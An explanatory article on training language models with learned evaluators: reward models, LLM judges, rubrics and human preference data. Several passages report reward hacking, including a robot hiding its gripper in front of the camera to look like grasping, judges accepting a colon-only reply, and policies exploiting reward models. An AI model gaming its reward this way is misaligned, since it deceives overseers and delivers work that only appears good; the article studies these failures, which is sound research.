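# Training one AI model on another model's judgement: learned evaluators in reinforcement learning

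## One model acts and another judges

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The system then changes so that the kinds of attempts that earn high rewards become more common. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each action it could take next. For a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole reply. The reward can come from the rules of a game, a short program, or a second model, called the evaluator, which developers have trained or instructed to tell good attempts from bad ones. A reward model is an evaluator that outputs a single number, usually after training on people's comparisons between answers. A judge is a language model that reads an attempt and gives a verdict, often with reasons.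 Many papers loosely call either one a verifier or a grader.

### Once round the loop

Suppose we want a model to answer medical questions well, and someone writes: "My father takes blood thinners and hit his head this morning. He feels fine. Does he need a doctor?" This question is invented, but the settings below are the ones Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts.

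The policy writes sixteen answers to the same question, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, then judges each answer against a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria that a stronger model had written for that question using a reference answer. For the head injury, "tells him to see a doctor urgently" might be essential, with a weight of 1.0. "Explains that bleeding can start hours later" might be important (0.7), "lists warning signs" optional (0.3), and "avoids telling him to stop his medicine on his own" a check for a pitfall (0.9). In one version of the method, the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. An answer that lacks only the warning signs gets 2.6 out of 2.9, or about 0.90. A friendly answer that lists the signs and doesn't tell him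 to stop his medicine, but suggests waiting to see how he feels, gets 1.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.41.

The training algorithm then compares the sixteen scores. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Because the policy uses the same parameters to produce every answer, the update also changes the probability of similar answers, including answers to other questions about falls or blood thinners. The slightly changed policy then answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

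Very little information passes from the judge to the policy. A judge may write a paragraph of reasons, but standard training keeps only the score and discards the text, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out. The answers also have to differ in quality. If all sixteen get the same score, none is above or below average, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however good the judge is. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) addresses this by adding constraints to prompts that have become too easy.

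### Why a second model

A program can score some tasks, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with an answer key or by running tests on code. Nobody knows how to write such a program for the head-injury question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an open-ended answer in medicine or science has to get facts, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning right at the same time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adds mathematical proofs and partial credit to the tasks that lack an exact checker.

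A doctor could judge the answers, but sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts make 320,000 in a single pass through the data. Lambert (2025), in the updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one preference judgement at about a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a leading model. One pass would therefore cost about $320,000 or more with people and less than $3,200 with a model. These totals are only a rough guide, because choosing between two answers is different work from checking one against a rubric. Time is probably a harder constraint than money. The current policy writes new answers in each round, so nobody can score them in advance, and training would have to stop every round while the doctors read.

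An evaluator is meant to let training reuse work that people do only once. People compare some answers, or write reference answers and criteria, and the evaluator uses that work to judge every later attempt. For example, in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), under an hour of one person's judgements guided about 70 hours of simulated practice at a backflip.

### What the score leaves out

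The true objective is what the designers want, in this case good medical answers. Training instead raises the proxy reward, which is the score the evaluator gives. The distinction hardly matters as long as the two rise and fall together. They diverge when the evaluator makes a mistake, or when it correctly applies criteria that omit something important.

A false positive is a bad attempt that the evaluator accepts. The judge might tick "tells him to see a doctor urgently" for an answer that merely mentions hospitals. A false negative is a good attempt that it rejects, perhaps because the answer gives the right advice in unexpected words. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, define the rates as conditional probabilities. Write *r\** for the reward the designer intends and *r̃* for the reward the evaluator gives, each either 0 or 1. Then

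false-positive rate = P(*r̃* = 1 | *r\** = 0)

false-negative rate = P(*r̃* = 0 | *r\** = 1)

Published figures don't always follow this convention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several candidate judges on answers to 1,000 medical prompts, comparing their verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the loop above, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria. It gave credit the panel withheld on 10.3% and withheld credit the panel gave on 6.8%. The three figures add up to 100%, so the two error figures are shares of all verdicts, and the false-positive rate as Gupta and Joshi define it must be higher than 10.3%. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was far more lenient, wrongly giving credit on 37.1% of criteria and wrongly withholding it on 1.0%.

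The panel in that test is a reference evaluator, a stronger measure that checks a training run without supplying its reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, and report that its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. No one can directly observe the true objective of an open-ended task, so every claim about an evaluator's accuracy is a comparison with a more trusted evaluator.

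This arrangement is dangerous because the policy is rewarded for whatever the evaluator accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting only of a colon. If a policy being trained under such a judge produces that response, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a good answer.

Even a few wrong rejections can do harm too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model they trained on its verdicts refused 98% of new questions of this kind. It still knew most of the capitals, and named 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know". To check the cause, they changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. This is strong evidence that the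 verdicts caused the refusals, though the figures may not carry over to tasks beyond this narrow category of trivia.

Designers also want to know how far training has moved the policy from where it started, and for that they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer *y* that the trained policy π produces to a prompt *x*. Compare its probability under π with its probability under the starting policy π₀, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average over many answers from the trained policy:

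KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over *y* from π of [log π(*y*|*x*) − log π₀(*y*|*x*)]

If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity measures only how far the policy has moved, which includes any movement that greatly improved it.

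### Four things that resemble an evaluator

A unit test supplies reward in the training loop, just as an evaluator does. Gunjal and colleagues treat an exact-match check as a special case of their method, a rubric with a single criterion. But a fixed program follows rules that somebody wrote down, which a programmer can read to find out why it failed an answer, whereas an evaluator extends examples, or instructions in ordinary language, to answers that nobody foresaw. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2", while unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. Language-model verifiers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% false negatives and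 33.6% false positives for a language-model verifier. There are exceptions, including one reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

The value function, or critic, is easier to confuse with an evaluator because it is also a learned network that outputs a score. It predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect from a half-finished answer, and the training algorithm uses that prediction to determine whether the answer did better or worse than expected. Lambert explains that a critic learns from the current policy's own attempts, so its targets shift as the policy changes. The critic has no independent standard of quality, so if the evaluator wrongly favours long answers, a perfectly accurate critic will predict high scores for them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on chat models, trains a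 critic, while GRPO uses the average score of the group instead.

This arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. But the discriminator judges whether a sample came from the real data, which is not always a measure of quality. A realistic photograph of a face is usually a good sample, but a genuine doctor's letter can contain bad advice. The generator also receives gradients through the discriminator, which indicate how to change each pixel, whereas the policy in the medical example gets one number per answer. Finally, a discriminator trains against the generator throughout, while most evaluators stay fixed during a run. Some researchers do retrain evaluators as the policy changes, or treat the evaluator as an agent with its own rewards.

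Lastly, a learned evaluator can be confused with a grader that developers use only to test finished models. The two may use the same model and instructions, and differ only in whether the scores feed back into training. A biased grader can distort a ranking of models, but only a policy trained on the grader's scores has adapted to its bias. Some experiments use one model in both roles. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to grade the trained models on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. On that test, their best method beat rewards from a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms, but some of that gain could come from answers that suit GPT-4o-mini. The smaller gain of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is much less open to this doubt because most of its marking needs no judge. More recent experiments tend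 to separate the roles. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, takes rewards from one verifier and evaluates the policy on held-out prompts with another, which it calls the golden verifier.

### From learned rewards to judges

Learned rewards are older than today's language models. Lambert names TAMER as one of the first systems with an approach like the modern one: people scored an agent's actions, and a model learned to predict their scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a research programme. From 2019 researchers applied it to language models, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. In the same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a language model to do some of the comparing of answers. Judges then spread as a cheap way to grade chatbots, and developers soon began to use them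 in place of reward models to produce training data. Training for mathematics and code moved away from learned evaluators for a while. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made answer-key rewards popular, was trained without neural reward models for reasoning because of their cost and because policies exploited them, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* recounts. Judges returned, with rubrics, for tasks without an answer key. By 2026 they had returned to mathematics too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rewards there that penalise spurious reasoning steps a right-or-wrong check would miss.

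## Training the evaluator on human judgements

GPT-4o-mini could judge the medical answers straight away because it could already follow a rubric, but a reward model has to learn from people how to judge. The usual method is to show people two attempts at the same task, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their choice. Researchers showed in 2017 that this works on hard tasks, and developers still use the method's central formula.

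### From choices to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using what became the standard method. They first collected several summaries of each post, from the current policy, its starting version, various baselines and the person who wrote the post. Hired raters then read the post with two of the summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 such choices.

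To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that could already write summaries and gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number. That layer starts out random, so at first the numbers are arbitrary. Training adjusts the network until the summaries people preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

This requires a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about a choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two attempts, then

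P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. The loss, which training lowers, is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

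loss = −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))

Suppose two answers to the question about the head injury score 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses the other answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training pushes the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second. The strength of the push (the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference) equals the probability the model gave the answer the person didn't choose. That is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the push is almost three times as strong when the person chooses the answer the model rated less likely.

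If 73 out of 100 people would choose the first answer, a gap of 1.0 fits best, and the average loss can't fall below about 0.58. So the gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better that answer is. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a summary without a typo to an otherwise identical one with one, so the best-fitting gap is large even though the improvement is tiny.

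In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, to collect more comparisons per sitting. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in many pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this overfitting and saved computation.

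### Why people compare instead of giving marks

One rater may score an output seven out of ten while another scores it five, and the same rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. Raters don't need a shared scale to say which of two outputs is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

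They also tested whether comparisons are easier for the network to learn from. To do this, they replaced the human with a program that knew each task's real reward, and trained one reward model on comparisons and another on exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games neither method was consistently better, so the advantage of comparisons depends on the task as well as on human psychology.

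A drawback of training on comparisons is that the scores have no absolute meaning. Adding 100 to both scores in a pair doesn't change their difference, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss would stay the same even if a different constant were added for each prompt. A score of 3 for a medical answer and 2 for a poem therefore doesn't show that the medical answer is better. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' own demonstrations. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, which removes any constant added for that prompt.

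A more worrying problem is that the model can't learn from a comparison whether either answer is acceptable. If both answers about the head injury are dangerous, the rater still picks one, and it goes into the training data as the winner.

### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether an agent could learn a difficult task when its only information about the goal came from people's choices. They used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as hopping, walking and balancing a pendulum, and seven Atari games. These were a good test because each already had a reward function, which the researchers used only as a reference evaluator. They hid it from the agent, even blacking out the score on the game screen.

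Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in the simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, or in the Atari games on the latest 3,000.

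The reward model scored each moment, and the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of the scores over each clip, so the model learned which moments were good from judgements about whole clips. They also assumed that people click at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits the effect of a careless click. They trained three reward models, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random.

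With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the real reward, though their training was less stable. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained with the same algorithm on the real score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past another, so an agent learns little from the score early on, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

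People saw less than 1% of what the agents did. For an Atari game, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of a 50-million-step run. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that the labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so there was already little to gain from reducing the labels further.

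The backflip was a more important demonstration because it had no existing reward function. One of the researchers judged about 900 pairs of clips, and a one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI reports that its staff also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. In other runs, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons), and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic (about 1,300).

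The researchers then tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, which worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same sequence of moves in endless volleys. A fixed set of human judgements, however accurate, covers only the behaviour that people saw. Here, people had seen only early clips from a policy that could hardly play, so the reward model learned only part of what makes good play, and the policy then got very good at that part.

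The reward model for the robots had only two layers of 64 units, and the experiment did not involve language.

### Marking success and progress

Some tasks are hard to judge by comparing attempts. The main alternative is a success classifier, an evaluator trained on single attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures. It outputs a probability *q* of success, and its loss is −log *q* for a success and −log(1 − *q*) for a failure. Unlike a preference score, *q* has an absolute meaning, so people should accept about 80% of the attempts that get 0.8. This requires the raters to share a standard of success. Robotics researchers have often used such classifiers, and have had to retrain them after robots learned behaviour that the classifiers wrongly scored as successful.

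In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used labels of this kind to train something between a classifier and a preference model. In each five-minute episode, a person asked an agent in a simulated 3D house questions or gave it instructions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub". Raters then scrolled through a recording and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. For example, picking up the tissue roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters weren't asked which of two episodes was better because the episodes might have nothing in common. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

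The team tried the direct approach of training a network to predict, for each moment, whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. This helped, but treating each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode worked significantly better. If a rater left only positive marks between an earlier moment and a later one, the later moment should score higher, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies as before. The reward at each step was the change in score since the previous step. The team also made artificial failures by pairing recordings with the wrong instruction or the wrong reply, which taught the model that good behaviour depends on what the person asked for.

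The agent first learned by imitating people. Reinforcement learning on the new rewards then roughly doubled its success at placing one object next to another. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, which is about 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. This is good evidence because the reward model played no part in scoring them. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six narrow test tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people.

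The team also repeated the cycle for building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent, and then collected and marked another 66,000 episodes of the new agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people. They call such reward models "local", meaning that their scores are useful only near the behaviour of the current policy. They worry that raters mark what they can see at the moment, so an agent might avoid a step that looks like a setback even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

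### How far raters agree

People often disagree in their judgements, which limits how clear a reward model trained on those judgements can be. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and had not gone through the screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. With two options, random choices would agree 50% of the time. The researchers who ran the summarisation study agreed with one another on only 73 ± 4% of pairs, so careless contractors can't fully explain the disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a more recent test of instruction following, collected four judgements per item from graduates, who agreed 67.0% of the time on average across 11 kinds of task.

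Some older figures for agreement between researchers and raters look much worse than they are. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the two groups agreed 38 ± 5% of the time on summaries and 44 ± 5% on the sentiment of a text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that these were choices among four options, where chance would give 25% agreement, and that the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

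InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters they had never seen with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something more general than the tastes of particular people. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a model could be right more often than that by always predicting the majority's choice. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, this agreement rate would imply a majority of about 84%, and a perfect model would be right that often. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%. The real limit is somewhere between, so the reward models may have had a lot left to learn or almost nothing.

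Random disagreement between raters tends to average out over many comparisons. Habits that most raters share are a bigger problem, because the reward model learns them. In the 2019 study, raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the policy ended up mostly copying. The raters thought the results were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters closely, answering their questions and checking their work, and reached 77 ± 2% agreement between raters and researchers. This makes the data more consistent, but it also brings the data closer to the researchers' views, which may differ from those of the eventual users.

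Length is another common bias. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words), but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. The extra length explained only part of people's preference for the largest model's summaries over the human-written ones, which fell by about five points, to roughly 65%, when the researchers corrected for length.

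Raters can also fail to see what happened. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera. This looked like grasping, and the raters approved it. The reward model was accurately predicting human judgement, and more data of the same kind would have made the problem worse. The researchers fixed it by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

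### Reward models now

Developers still use the Bradley–Terry loss, but most of the labels no longer come directly from people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with this loss alone, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People carefully checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, looked for new pairs that resembled its mistakes, and repeated this eight times. They used no people for the remaining tens of millions of pairs, relying instead on agreement between reward models, language models and the existing labels.

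Their comparisons of methods suggest that human judgement still matters. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the starting reward model's average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how people worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, it was 0.4 points, which may be noise, since the datasets in that test already differed by up to 0.6 points. When they had guidelines for each item and could use search engines, run code and consult language models, it was 3.2 points. Quick, unaided choices were enough to teach a backflip, but they seem to add little to a modern reward model. These tests cover only the first round of one company's process, so the exact sizes of the gains shouldn't carry much weight.

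Carefully prepared data also seem to reduce the bias towards style. Liu and colleagues used a test in which the worse answer sometimes has the more impressive style. Their earlier 27-billion-parameter model chose correctly 88.9% of the time when style favoured the better answer, but only 42.1% of the time, which is below chance, when it favoured the worse one. The best of the new models trained only on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and scored 97.0% and 86.5% respectively.

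Researchers mostly measure a reward model by how often it picks the right answer from a prepared set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and most did worst at checking whether answers followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

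A good score on this test is strong evidence that a reward model can choose well among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, and the quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. The score predicted training results much less well. In 17 PPO experiments, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model itself. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with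 the results of PPO training, and the correlations for two older sets of tests were even lower. A likely reason for these weak correlations is that a benchmark's answers stay fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

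## Language models as judges

A reward model's standards are hidden in its parameters, and changing them means retraining the model. With a language model as the judge, designers can write a prompt that describes what makes a good attempt, and the model judges each attempt against that description. They can then change the standards by editing the prompt instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

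A judge can also reason before it gives a verdict. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested this on 438 pairs of replies in which one reply was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. Larger models chose the better reply significantly more often when they first wrote out their reasoning, which brought them closer to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Averaging over five separate chains of reasoning improved their accuracy slightly further. In the most successful version of the medical experiment, however, Gunjal and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to begin its reply with a rating from 1 to 10, so any reasons would have come too late to affect the rating.

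Judges are also less consistent than reward models. A reward model computes its score, so the same attempt gets the same number each time, whereas a judge usually samples its verdict with some randomness. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, in which a production judge scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. In GRPO, a difference like that would make one copy more probable and another less probable, even though they are identical.

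### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest way to help a judge is to show it a good reference answer alongside the question and the policy's attempt. If the question has a short answer, the judge can give a yes or no verdict on whether the two answers match. For open-ended medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the two answers on accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness and give a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. An expert can contribute human judgement by writing the reference, although in practice a stronger model often writes it.

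The reference made a large difference. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 23.9% when its training rewards came from a judge that saw only the question and the attempt, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference. A policy trained to imitate expert answers directly scored only 20.4%, so good answers seem more useful here as a standard for judging than as examples to copy.

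However, one good answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so the judge may rate a reply lower simply because it takes a different but equally sound approach.

### Applying written principles

Principles, by contrast, give the judge general criteria but no information about the particular question. The best-known early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and Anthropic's assistant had learned to be evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would instead refuse such requests and explain why, and they tried to train it without human labels for harmlessness, using only about ten principles in ordinary language.

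The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it, usually repeating both steps several times with randomly drawn principles. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better satisfied a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both. That reward model then supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. The judge model took over part of the human raters' job of comparing replies, but it did not score the policy during reinforcement learning.

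People still contributed the principles, a few worked examples for the prompts, and all the comparisons of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should write them in future. They also argue that principles make training more transparent, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise what they reward. The principles do seem to make the goals of training clearer, but they are short and leave a lot to interpretation, so someone who has read all ten still doesn't know how the judge will apply them to a hard case. The researchers also warn that automating these decisions could obscure them.

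Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harmlessness. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, since the AI judge had no part in the final test. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement probably came from a better description of the goal, which human raters could have followed too.

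### Checking a rubric

A rubric, like the one for the head injury, is specific to one task, so it can combine a principle's clarity about what matters with a reference answer's detail. Some criteria describe things the answer should do and others describe faults, and Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that covers both:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

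Every weight counts as a positive number here. Suppose a rubric has three desired criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of 2. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault, but misses the third criterion, gets 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 out of a possible 12, or about 0.83. If it committed the fault, it would get 8 out of 12, or about 0.67.

Oddly, a blank answer gets 2/12 because it avoids the fault. This is harmless in itself, because rewarding avoided faults gives the same ranking as subtracting points for committed ones. The two methods differ only by a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes. It matters more whether the rubric lists any faults at all. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every criterion had a positive weight.

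One question in the data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because a full correction could be dangerous. The rubric treats recommending about 150 as essential, with a weight of 5, and gives explaining the partial correction a weight of 4. A judge that knows little medicine can check both criteria, because the medical judgement went into the reference answer, which a model then turned into criteria. If the reference answer were wrong, the judge would reward the wrong dose just as reliably.

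Besides adding up weights, the researchers had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They think fixed weights can be brittle, though such weights make it easier to see why an answer got its score. A third version used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and free of errors, and did worse than versions with criteria written for each question.

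They also compared sources for the criteria, using the 1,000 HealthBench prompts described earlier. Rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, and rubrics written by people led to 34.8%. Rubrics that the model wrote without reference answers led to 32.0%. Gunjal and colleagues write that even this weakest version significantly outperformed direct comparison with a reference, but that method scored 31.7%, only 0.3 points lower. A rubric written without expert knowledge doesn't seem clearly better than showing the judge a good answer.

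Omitting reference answers reduced performance less when a better model wrote the rubrics. Of six models that wrote rubrics without references, GPT-4o did best, and the policy trained on its rubrics scored 34.2%. Perhaps a stronger model already has more of the information that a reference answer would provide.

It would be a mistake to read much into the smallest differences.

A set-up that appears to be the same in two comparisons scores 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other, so a gap of about a point, such as the one between human and model-written rubrics, may be noise. In the second comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the faults made no difference. A broad set of criteria seems to matter more than careful weighting. The researchers suspect that the faults added nothing because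 a model cannot easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

Rubrics may also let developers use cheaper judges. Adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. But the score rose only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger.

Developers can use rubrics and exact checks together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions gave better results than using either alone.

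### When the less accurate judge trains the better policy

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics directly with the reward models described in the previous section. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used several answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned these into yes-or-no questions weighted from 0 to 100.

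The same large model then judged two answers to each instruction. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce randomness. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether the letter R appears three times, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each stored pair more probable relative to the worse one. The judge scored no new answers as the policy changed, so this experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a long time.

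People had almost no part in the judging. They wrote the original instructions, and the researchers added one general requirement to every checklist after early policies learned to describe an answer instead of giving it.

The comparison policies learned from pairs chosen in other ways, including by Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then one of the leading reward models, and by the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. Higher scores are better:

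| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | Judge alone | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the checklist did better on all of them. The last two measure more general helpfulness, and the reward model did slightly better on one and much better on the other, so the paper's title claims more than its results show. The comparison between the last two columns is more convincing because both used the same judge, and adding checklists and programs improved every score.

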